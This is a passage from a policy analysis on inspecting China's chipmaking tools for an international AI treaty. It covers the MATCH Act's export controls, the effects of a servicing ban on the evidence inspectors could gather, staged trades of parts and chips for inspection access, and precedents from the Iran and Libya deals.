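A country that accepts inspectors because it needs scanners may resent the inspectors, and a later government could reject the agreement as imposed by foreigners. China might also refuse even a small concession for fear of what would follow. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns believed that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. The refusal may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Beijing could likewise see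 a request for its scanner numbers as the first of many demands.

Equal terms would reduce this risk. A Chinese leader could more easily defend an agreement that sent Chinese inspectors to ASML and Applied Materials than one that only admitted foreigners to SMEE. Equal terms would also raise R, which in the model keeps China in the agreement after relief has lost its value. They wouldn't remove the risk, since the allies would still be offering something China badly wanted and could get nowhere else.

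If China repudiated the agreement anyway, the other governments would lose access to the factories but would still have the inspectors' count of scanners built until then. Suppose inspectors left at the end of 2030 after four years of watching the factory gates, and the factories could build at most 40 scanners a year. Two years later, the other governments would be unsure about up to 80 scanners, plus any that the inspectors had missed. Without the agreement, they would be unsure about every domestic scanner built since 2026.

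## Do export controls preserve leverage or use it up?

Export controls give the allies most of their leverage over inspection, because the allies can only offer China relief from restrictions that exist. But the controls may also reduce that leverage, because a fab that can't buy from ASML has a reason to buy from Aishengna. Congress spent much of 2026 on the MATCH Act, a bill that would tighten the controls sharply. The bill would also restrict the repair visits that keep ASML informed about its scanners, which could reduce the evidence available to inspectors.

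The United States and its allies built the present controls in steps. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) dates the start to 2018, when the first Trump administration began working with the Dutch to keep EUV scanners out of China. The Biden administration restricted American chipmaking tools in October 2022, and in January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan informally agreed to limit some lithography sales. Both countries then wrote their own rules, but the Dutch didn't extend theirs to further immersion scanners and measuring tools until September 2024, according to Fedasiuk and Torres of the think tank AEI in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). That December, the United States added more tools and restricted software that helps older scanners with multiple patterning. It had made no substantive change since then, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in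 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

### What the MATCH Act would do

Members of both parties introduced House and Senate versions of the MATCH (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) Act in April 2026. The announcement, *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026), describes the bill's targets as "chokepoint" machines that adversaries can't build themselves.

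The original House text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would block sales to China of all immersion scanners, however old or imprecise, and of certain etching and deposition tools. It would exempt fabs in China that foreign companies already own.

The bill names 15 Chinese companies as deserving comprehensive controls. Five make or design chips (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC) and the other ten are equipment companies, including SMEE, Naura and AMEC. That list is only a statement of opinion, but the binding clauses would cover the facilities of every Chinese maker of chipmaking tools, including Aishengna, which the bill doesn't name. Foreign companies couldn't sell these facilities anything that contains American parts or depends on American technology.

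Foreign companies would also need a licence to service equipment at the covered facilities, and officials would normally refuse it. Servicing would include installation, repair, remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and the United States could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. After that, it would impose the controls itself through its foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. The rule could cover ASML's scanners because they use light sources from Cymer, ASML's California subsidiary.

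ChinaTalk considers the House and Senate versions identical in substance. The Senate bill has a more diplomatic tone and recommends "positive incentives" for allies, while the House bill relies more on pressure. ChinaTalk also describes the controls as nearly permanent, but the original House bill would expire after five years.

Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reports that the House bill's sponsors then dropped several restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but kept the ban on immersion scanners. The revised draft still required licences for servicing, according to AllMind AI's *U.S. lawmakers scale back bill targeting Chinese chipmaking*. In December, negotiators softened the servicing rules again. ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would no longer face an outright ban, according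 to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

Supporters hoped to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has approved every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the plan on 3 December 2026. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Five days later, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the act was too broad and might slip to 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time.

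The text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is time-stamped that evening. None of the titles of its nine divisions mentions export controls, although the last division, "Other Matters", is a catch-all that could cover them. The act's place in the final bill was therefore unconfirmed on 8 December.

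### Keeping China dependent

Supporters of the act, such as CNAS, argue that controls on chipmaking machines restrict China for longer than controls on chips. The EUV ban is their best evidence. Without EUV, SMIC has to expose critical layers several times. AEI cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent.

Allied companies can still sell some immersion scanners to China and service those already there. AEI and CNAS want to close both gaps. AEI calculates that Chinese buyers acquired about 90 of the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped worldwide in 2024.

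Based on AEI's own figures, the second gap seems far more important. Each of those scanners can make at most 2.4 million wafer passes a year, so 90 could make 216 million. If a wafer of advanced chips needs roughly 100 passes, that is enough for about 2 million wafers. Huawei aims to make 1.6 million processor dies in 2026. At 60 dies per wafer and a 20 percent yield, it would need about 130,000 wafers, less than a tenth of the theoretical capacity of one year's purchases. Real scanners stop for repairs and also print memory and phone chips, but the margin is wide. A ban on new scanners would therefore do little to slow Huawei soon, and the allies' immediate leverage lies mostly in parts and servicing.

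Some experts expect China's scanners to fail within a year of a servicing ban, but ChinaTalk doubts that the fabs would stop. It expects replacement parts to be a bigger problem than labour. For example, the lasers in DUV scanners wear out, and they usually come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, though the Chinese company RSLaser might supply substitutes. If the scanners did fail, ChinaTalk thinks China's advanced chipmaking could stop for some years.

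### Giving Chinese fabs a reason to buy at home

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October 2026 that the act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported his remarks in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) and also quoted two Chinese analysts. One expected Chinese lithography tools to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. The other said the restrictions had limited some advanced equipment in the short term but hadn't stopped Chinese companies from replacing foreign tools.

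The mechanism ASML and Global Times describe is plausible, though both have obvious reasons to oppose the act. Aishengna needs customers to improve its machines, but Chinese fabs would rather buy from ASML while they can, and a ban removes that option.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* explicitly makes the same argument about leverage. It recommends selling China more critical technology, on the theory that a country has power over customers who can't do without its products. By this reasoning, every cut in exports reduces Washington's later influence. The argument is persuasive when a supplier might one day threaten to stop selling. But if the supplier never carries out the threat, the buyer can build up a large stock of machines, as Chinese fabs did in 2024.

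The risk of driving customers away differs by tool. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the standard that advanced chips require, so a ban on foreign ones would mostly shift sales to Naura and AMEC. Chinese fabs have no adequate replacement for ASML's scanners, so a ban on those would hurt the fabs first and help Aishengna later.

Both sides could be right over different periods. In the simple model of when China accepts inspection, the allies' leverage is V(1 − s), where V is the value of relief to China and s is the share of tools that China can make. Suppose relief from today's controls is worth 60, relief from stricter ones would be worth 100, and s is 0.3. The stricter controls give the allies more leverage at first, 70 against 42. But suppose they speed up Chinese toolmaking, so that s rises by 0.1 a year, compared with 0.05 under today's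 controls. After four years, leverage is 30 in both cases, and from then on the stricter controls leave the allies with less. If the stricter controls don't speed up Chinese toolmaking, they give the allies more leverage throughout.

The numbers are invented, but they show why timing matters. A US government that expected to negotiate inspection within two years could reasonably want the stricter controls. If the talks took six years, as Euratom's did, the extra leverage would run out before they ended.

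Negotiators can also trade stricter controls for concessions only if someone has the authority to lift them. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in a law that limits the president's discretion, because American negotiators could blame Congress and refuse to discuss chipmaking tools. Such a law would help keep the controls in place but make them harder to trade. The original House bill lets officials relax the controls imposed on an ally's products once that ally adopts its own controls, but it has no equivalent provision for Chinese concessions.

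### Did the controls cause China's progress?

The timing of China's purchases fits more than one explanation.

| Year | Main controls | Purchases by Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US restrictions in October | About 10% of equipment is domestic |
| 2023 | Allied agreement in January, followed by Japanese and Dutch rules | Stockpiling of foreign tools under way |
| 2024 | Wider Dutch rules in September and US rules in December | About 90 immersion scanners; China provides over a third of ASML's revenue |
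| 2025 | No major new rules, but CXMT loses American tools in January | 35% of equipment is domestic; China provides 27% of ASML's revenue |
| 2026 | MATCH Act under debate | ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue |

The domestic share more than tripled in the three years after the 2022 American controls, which supports ASML's argument. But Beijing wanted this result long before the controls. Its 2015 industrial strategy, Made in China 2025, aimed to build up domestic chipmaking, and state funds have since put tens of billions of dollars into the industry. @lithos_graphein, the anonymous lithography engineer, traces China's failed attempts to build advanced lithography back nearly two decades. Still, even CNAS, which supports the act, accepts that American controls have intensified China's efforts.

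The fall in China's share of ASML's revenue is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks. Chinese fabs had stockpiled scanners before the Dutch rules tightened and may have needed fewer afterwards. ASML was also selling more to customers elsewhere because of demand for AI chips, which would reduce China's share even if Chinese orders had stayed the same.

Companies that expect a new control may first respond by buying more foreign tools. AEI says the slow Dutch response gave Chinese companies two years to stockpile. The MATCH Act would create a similar but shorter window of 150 days, which Washington could extend. At the 2024 rate of 90 scanners a year, China could receive about 37 in that time, or 59 with the full extension, if ASML could supply them and the Dutch allowed it. The House bill would require officials seeking an extension to explain how they were preventing stockpiling.

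Comparing types of tool can't isolate the effect of the controls either. Chinese companies have gained least in lithography, where the controls are tightest, but they should have gained most there if controls were the main cause of substitution. They supplied 18 percent of lithography purchases in 2025, or about 1 percent of China's needs by CSIS's lower figure. The likely reason they gained so little is that scanners are harder to make, which is also partly why governments chose to control them.

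Comparing the memory makers YMTC and CXMT would be a better test, because YMTC lost access to American tools well before CXMT did. If YMTC switched to domestic machines in 2023 and 2024 while CXMT kept buying American ones, the controls were probably the cause. No breakdown of their purchases by year and supplier seems to be public.

Even that test would leave out the effect of controls on policy. In December 2025, after three years of American restrictions, Beijing introduced its requirement to buy half of new equipment domestically. It continued a policy from 2015 but may also have been a response to the controls. Aishengna's founding in August 2023, seven months after the three-way agreement on lithography, could likewise reflect the earlier policy, the controls or both. The evidence supports the claim that controls sped up an existing programme, but not any estimate of how many years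 they added or removed.

### Why the allies object

The Dutch government's main objection is that it should decide what Dutch companies export. Trade minister Sjoerdsma and Prime Minister Jetten promised to do everything they can to stop the act, and Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against it in Washington in the second week of December. Members of the Dutch parliament back the government, and some want protective measures at the European level, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, insists that allies should agree on controls through consultation.

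The MATCH Act also puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan estimates that the restrictions would reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent, as reported in 葉's *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (2026). CNAS acknowledges that allies resent giving up Chinese revenue while American companies are still allowed to sell some advanced AI chips to China.

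CSIS also objects that the Dutch and Japanese governments can't legally impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports with military uses. Yet both tightened their own rules after the 2023 agreement, so the obstacle can't be absolute. CSIS is more convincing about retaliation. After the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China retaliated against the company, and the disruption shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

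ChinaTalk cites a precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to resume work, and Washington withdrew the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time because the Netherlands and Japan have negotiated over chip tools for years and already accept some American jurisdiction over them.

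Even so, a quarrel could make a treaty harder to verify. An inspectorate would need the sales and service records of ASML and Tokyo Electron, and could get them only with the help of the Dutch and Japanese governments. If those governments had just lost a fight over who controls the companies, they might be slower to hand over the records to a system led by Washington.

### What a servicing ban would do to the evidence

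A ban on sales alone would deprive inspectors of little information. ASML's list of scanners delivered to China would stop growing, but it would still set an upper limit on the number of foreign machines there, apart from second-hand imports. A ban on servicing would deprive them of more, because without service visits they would have to rely on delivery records, which show only where a machine was first sent.

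ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools, replace parts and do preventive maintenance. These engineers know whether a machine is still there and still running. From the operating data that ASML collects, an inspectorate could presumably also work out how many wafers a scanner was printing, and perhaps whether its owner had switched to finer patterns.

Most of the engineers are Chinese, and the companies hire them locally. ChinaTalk expects them to stay in China if their employers leave, and to repair the same machines for better pay. A servicing ban could therefore cut off ASML's information about the scanners almost at once but take years to stop them from working.

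The gap would be hard to fill. Suppose ASML stops servicing 350 scanners and inspectors arrive two years later to find 250. The fabs say they stripped the other 100 for parts. With components swapped between machines and no service history since the cutoff, inspectors would struggle to tell whether the missing scanners had been stripped or moved to a secret fab. Nuclear inspectors try to avoid this problem by keeping an unbroken record of where monitored items have been, which they call continuity of knowledge.

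The original House bill would also end most lawful sales of foreign parts to Chinese toolmakers. Inspectors would then lose suppliers' sales records that could help them estimate how many scanners Aishengna is building.

In return, American officials would have to give Congress a yearly list of the covered fabs and their owners. If Washington shared the list, inspectors could compare it with China's declaration, but they couldn't use it to tell whether a scanner was missing because it would name only buildings and companies.

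The softer rule reported in December could avoid much of the damage if officials approved servicing often enough. If ASML needed permission for each servicing job, its applications would presumably identify the machine and the fab. Officials could also make permission conditional on a report of the scanner's serial number, location and condition.

### Copying the scanners left behind

@lithos_graphein's main objection to a servicing ban is that it would give Aishengna free access to ASML's fleet. The engineer compares this to flying 350 B-21 stealth bombers to China and leaving them there. The engineer considers the machine data even more valuable than the hardware, and argues that a Chinese toolmaker with that data could build its own immersion scanners, so export controls would no longer matter.

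CNAS replies that Chinese engineers already gain expertise when foreign companies sell and service the machines. ChinaTalk's account of local hiring supports this. If Chinese staff now do most of the routine work, much of the knowledge has already reached China, and continued servicing would spread more of it.

Copying may also be harder than @lithos_graphein fears. According to an article in War on the Rocks, much of what makes a scanner reliable is experience that ASML and its suppliers gained over decades of testing, failures and repairs. A competitor can't recover that experience by measuring parts. Asia Times relays a claim, based on one American commentator's post on X, that a Chinese company took an ASML scanner apart, couldn't reassemble it and had to call ASML for help. If the claim is true, the service contract didn't prevent the attempt, but reverse engineering wasn't enough to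 produce a working machine.

The contract still gives fabs a reason to leave their scanners intact, since a fab that breaks one may need ASML to fix it. Without ASML, the fabs would have to find Chinese suppliers for every part that wears out. Those suppliers would probably learn to make spares long before anyone in China could copy a whole scanner. But Aishengna would no longer have to import the parts they learned to make, so inspectors would have fewer purchases to trace.

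## What could be traded for inspection access?

In return for inspection access, the allies could offer China repairs by ASML's engineers, spare parts, finished AI chips, immersion scanners or EUV scanners. They could also take Chinese companies off their sanctions lists. The allies would want an offer that Beijing values highly and that they could withdraw if the inspectors had to leave, but few offers meet both conditions.

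### Ranking the offers

In this rough ranking, 1 means most valuable to China or easiest to take back.

| Offer | Worth to China | Ease of taking back | What China keeps if the offer ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV scanners | 1 | 5 | Machines it can't yet build, for as long as it can maintain them |
| Spare parts and servicing | 2 | 1 | Repaired machines and any parts in stock |
| Immersion scanners | 3 | 4 | Machines that could print chips for decades |
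| Finished AI chips | 4 | 2 | Chips that stay useful for a few years |
| Removal from sanctions lists | 5 | 3 | Whatever the companies bought in the meantime |

EUV scanners would be the most valuable offer because China has no substitute for them. Servicing would be next, since about 350 immersion scanners in China depend on it. New immersion scanners would be worth less because the existing ones already have ample capacity for Huawei's AI processors. Removing a company from a sanctions list would help it less than it might seem, because the EUV ban and several other controls apply to all of China.

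Chips are the hardest offer to assess. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Chinese AI companies therefore have good reason to want foreign chips, but Beijing has limited how many they can buy.

Parts and servicing do best on the two measures combined. But withdrawing them may take a year or more to hurt, and fabs could stockpile parts in the meantime. Suppliers could limit stockpiling by sending a new laser component only when the fab returned the worn-out one. The returned parts would also give inspectors some evidence of how heavily each scanner was being used.

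Access to computers in the United States would be even easier to withdraw, because no hardware would leave the country. Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note *Recursive Self-Denial* examines a scenario in which Chinese companies rent AI computing through large American cloud providers. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests offering tightly controlled access to Anthropic's Mythos model in exchange for Chinese restraint. Beijing would probably concede less for either kind of access than for hardware it controls, since it is trying to depend less on American technology.

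### The draft treaty's rules on transfers

The MIRI draft already restricts AI chips less than the tools for making them. Scher and colleagues propose a presumption of approval for AI chip sales between treaty members, with the inspectorate tracking each shipment. Sales of the tools would need the unanimous consent of the Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert the tools or leave the treaty. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor tools, which is one of the draft's main incentives to join.

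The draft is stricter on chipmaking tools than on chips because the tools last longer. Based on AEI's figures, an immersion scanner running at its theoretical limit could print about 24,000 advanced wafers a year. At 60 processors per wafer and a 20 percent yield, that would be about 288,000 working processors.

By comparison, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If they cost about as much as H100s did in 2025, that was around 77,000 chips, or just over 300,000 a year. One scanner could in theory make nearly that many processors every year for decades. Real output would be much lower, and the processors would be weaker than Nvidia's. But even at a tenth of its theoretical output, the scanner would take about 11 years to make as many processors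 as Nvidia would sell China in one year at that rate.

The transfer rules would be hard to apply to China's own tools. The rules also cover domestic sales, so the United States could veto Aishengna's sale of a scanner to SMIC, and China could veto Applied Materials' sale of a deposition machine to Intel. Inspectors would learn of each new scanner before it reached a fab, but neither government is likely to give the other that much power over its industry. The two governments might agree to approve each other's domestic sales automatically once inspectors had recorded the machine.

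The draft also leaves tools for other advanced chips unrestricted between members. An immersion scanner could fall under either rule, because a fab can buy it for phone chips and later use it for AI processors. An annex would have to settle which rule applies and address spare parts and repairs, which the draft's definition of chipmaking equipment doesn't mention.

### Trading in three stages

Governments that distrust each other can trade in small steps, so that neither loses much if the other stops. One version would start with servicing and leave chips until last:

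1. **Declaration for servicing.** China lists its fabs and chipmaking tools, including domestic ones. In return, the allies guarantee repairs for the foreign machines on the list, and American toolmakers resume work at the advanced fabs they left.
2. **Verified baseline for parts.** Inspectors check the list against what they find. Suppliers then send parts in small batches.
3. **Continuing access for chips.** Inspectors watch Chinese toolmakers' gates and revisit the fabs. Each quarter that they have full access, China can buy an agreed number of AI chips.

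In the first stage, China has a reason to declare every foreign scanner, because ASML wouldn't repair an undeclared one. It has no such reason to declare Aishengna's machines, so the allies shouldn't offer much in exchange for China's list of scanners until inspectors have checked it.

| After stage | If China quits, the allies hold | If the allies quit, China holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An unchecked list, plus engineers' reports on the foreign machines | Recently repaired scanners |
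| 2 | A verified count of foreign and domestic tools | Repaired scanners and a small stock of parts |
| 3 | The verified count, updated to the day inspectors left | The parts, and chips that will age within a few years |

If China bought 75,000 chips a quarter and quit after two years, it would have 600,000. If the chips had a useful life of four years, the oldest would be obsolete two years after China quit and the rest within another two. The allies could still use the inspectors' record of domestic scanners after that.

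The exchange is less balanced than the table suggests, because the allies can stop their deliveries but China can't take back its list of fabs. American officials could still use the list to choose sanctions targets. China could reduce that risk by submitting the list in encrypted form and unlocking it site by site as the allies delivered what they had promised.

The size of each delivery also matters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of an AI slowdown between two countries, finds that an agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If China received a year's worth of chips in one shipment and then quit, the United States could have too little time to respond. The model also finds that racing remains a stable outcome even when both countries would gain from restraint, so well-designed stages can make a deal safer but don't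 ensure that the countries will reach one.

### Sanctions relief for Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers gave Iran sanctions relief in exchange for limits on its nuclear program and inspections of it. Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia. It also let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The main nuclear sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, the day the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required first steps.

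Negotiators designed the Iran nuclear deal's reversal clause, known as snapback, so that Russia and China couldn't protect Iran with a veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious Iranian breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. A chip treaty could similarly stop shipments each quarter unless both the United States and China voted to continue them.

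Snapback gave Iran no remedy if the United States broke the deal. President Trump withdrew in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within its limits. Leaving was easy because Congress had never repealed its sanctions laws. President Obama had suspended the sanctions with waivers that needed regular renewal, and Trump stopped renewing the waivers. Many European companies then left Iran to avoid losing American business.

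Iran kept to the limits for about another year, then exceeded them in steps. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August, and UN sanctions returned in September, though Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. A wider war followed in 2026.

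The deal gave inspectors five years of unusually good access, including almost three after the Americans left. This is some evidence that access can outlast the relief given in exchange for it. But Chinese negotiators would notice that the United States, which was providing the relief, quit first. They would probably want protection against another American withdrawal, such as a right to expel inspectors and restrict mineral exports if Washington ended relief before the inspectorate had found a violation.

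### Libya's bargain

In December 2003, after months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, a much larger concession than inspection access. American and British teams began removing the most sensitive nuclear equipment within weeks. The United States lifted most trade sanctions in 2004, but did not remove Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 2006.

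In 2011 NATO countries bombed Gaddafi's forces in response to an uprising, and rebels killed him. Libya hadn't broken the 2003 bargain, in which Gaddafi gave up equipment he couldn't quickly replace in return for relations that other governments could end. North Korean officials have since cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. China would risk less by letting inspectors count its scanners, because it would keep the machines.

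A separate Libyan settlement is a more useful model. In 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million to the family of each victim of the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing. It put the money in escrow, and each family was due $4 million when UN sanctions ended, $4 million when American sanctions ended and $2 million when the United States took Libya off its terrorism list. The last deadline passed before the United States had removed Libya from the list, so the families waited until 2008 for the final $2 million.

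The allies and China could put spare parts in escrow. A neutral country could hold six months' supply and release it to China if the allies ended the deal without cause, or return it to the suppliers if China expelled the inspectors. Someone would still have to decide who was at fault, and a missed deadline can hold up even money already set aside, as it did for the Lockerbie families.

### Threats as well as offers

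In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, published by Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that offers alone won't be enough to secure a deal. They wrote after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development. They think China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so they argue that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and to give up throttling in exchange for a slowdown by both countries.

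Tighter export controls are an obvious way to constrain China. In the simple model of when China accepts inspection, a credible threat of tighter controls makes relief more valuable because refusing inspection would leave China worse off. Threatening to ban servicing, without actually banning it, can also preserve evidence, because ASML's engineers stay in the fabs and keep seeing the machines.

A threat persuades China to sign only if signing would prevent the punishment, so it won't work if Congress has imposed controls that the president can't lift. A public threat can also prompt Chinese fabs to stockpile, as they did before the last Dutch rules took effect.

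Goldstein and Salib's condition about second place also limits what the allies can offer. If China received only older Nvidia chips while American companies used the newest, a slowdown could make the gap permanent. A deal would need either to give China a way to catch up or to limit American computing too.

### What happened to the chip licences

Since 2025 the United States has repeatedly traded chip access, but not for inspection. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, reports that Trump had first asked for 20 percent. In December he agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 percent share. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls this a "pay-to-play scheme". In January 2026 the Commerce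 Department stopped presuming that it would refuse H200 licences and began reviewing applications one by one, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

Beijing responded cautiously, reportedly planning to limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies. In July, a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Beijing's own case-by-case import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

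Nvidia then sold its $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in a single quarter, but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Beijing's caution could mean that it values chips less than independence. But McGuire, the former official who favours tighter controls, said in an October 2025 interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025) that China's show of disdain for Nvidia was probably a bargaining tactic to get the newer Blackwell chips. The later sales show real demand once Beijing allowed purchases, so chips are worth something in a deal. But they are a poor choice for the first stage, since a government that rations them itself won't feel much pressure when another government withholds them.

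The history also suggests that China can get export controls eased by conceding less than inspection access. In November 2025 the United States suspended a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes export controls as becoming a broader instrument of trade policy. Once Washington trades away a control for revenue or minerals, it has to restore that control before it can trade it for inspection access.

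### The talks in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May without signing anything (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At their September summit, they agreed to create an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments could use it for a first exchange of information about tools, though neither has announced plans to do so.

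Days before the two sides met again in Shenzhen in November, Washington restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to Chinese companies. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) links the rule to divisions within the Trump administration. The rule set back the talks but gave Washington another restriction it could offer to relax.

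Disputes over chips and export controls remained after the Shenzhen meeting (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its own account, China promised more cooperation on AI. An agreement about military decisions doesn't require inspectors in fabs, so it is only a small step towards verification.

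China wants relief from export controls. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". But China threatened countermeasures, and Beijing and Washington had only until 10 January 2027 to extend their trade truce. Negotiators with a few weeks left are more likely to exchange concessions on tariffs, minerals and chip licences than to design an inspectorate.

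### Can the president still offer relief?

The president can relax many of the controls without Congress, because they are regulations. The January licensing change and the November restrictions show how quickly an administration can loosen or tighten them. Washington can therefore quickly reward a Chinese declaration, but any promise of future relief is also less reliable.

Congress may take some of this power away. The MATCH Act would ban immersion scanners by law, and in December lawmakers were also moving to ban sales of Blackwell chips. Neither ban would necessarily end the staged exchange. The softened version of the MATCH Act lets officials license servicing, so Washington could still offer repairs in the first stage, and a Blackwell ban would leave older chips for the third. Congress could leave Washington more to offer by letting the president waive a ban once inspectors had verified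 China's baseline, though a later president could end such waivers just as easily, as the Iran deal showed.

The White House also can't offer everything alone, because the Netherlands and Japan have their own export rules. The three governments would have to agree in advance on what they would supply and when they would stop. Otherwise China could lose access to American parts while still receiving Dutch ones, or keep its promises and have one U.S. ally refuse to deliver.

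### Does relief arm a rival?

Many American security experts oppose chip sales to China on any terms. When the administration relaxed controls in 2025, critics including Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, called it "a strategic misstep" in a letter quoted in Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025). The sales are large enough to support their concern. Huawei may produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, according to an estimate Hudson cites. A B300 is very roughly two and a half times as fast as an H200, so the 77,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold China in one quarter would equal about 31,000 B300s, or between a fifth and a half of Huawei's output for the year.

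Rhodium Group estimates what the ratio of American to Chinese AI computing would be under different policies. In its transactional scenario, Chinese companies rent computing from American providers. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American advantage in 2030 | Transactional approach | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
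| China's chip production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| China's chip production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Relief would therefore reduce the US lead much more if China's own chip production fell short of expectations. American officials can't tell which row applies without knowing how many working tools China has, which inspectors would count. This is a reason to offer servicing and parts in exchange for the baseline count before offering much computing power.

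A Brookings article defending looser controls argued that strict ones may be unnecessary because AI progress had plateaued, but AI has advanced since then. A better defence of looser controls is that chips sold under a treaty would go to declared data centres, where inspectors could check that nobody used them for forbidden training. The chips Nvidia sold in 2026 came with no such inspections, so the United States accepted much of the risk in return for a share of the revenue.

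The reply is weaker for tools and repairs. A serviced scanner can print processors for a secret data centre, and inspectors at declared sites might never see those processors. Servicing would be worth that risk only if the allies learned more about hidden production from the declaration and visits than they could from ASML's engineers, who still make repairs in China without any treaty.

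## Could Western and Chinese toolmakers be inspected on equal terms?

Chinese and Western toolmakers could follow the same rules for counting machines. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan and China would list their advanced tools in one registry, under one definition, and open it to the same inspectors. The effects would still be unequal, because the three allies would learn how many scanners China makes, which they can't easily find out otherwise, while Chinese inspectors would get closer to technology that China can't yet build.

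No published proposal appears to name both Western and Chinese toolmakers. Scher and colleagues mention ASML when they describe the supply chain, but their draft assigns its duties to governments. The registry below is therefore a sketch of how those duties might work.

### Which tools would count?

A fair registry would define tools by what they can do, regardless of who made them. The original House text of the MATCH Act, the bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools, covers tools that no adversary country makes in high volume and to the market leader's standard. That may suit an export control, but a registry with this rule would drop each type of tool once China could make it at that volume and standard. The bill also covers every immersion scanner, however imprecise. A registry needs this kind of rule because a government could use even a slow, inaccurate scanner to make AI chips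 in secret.

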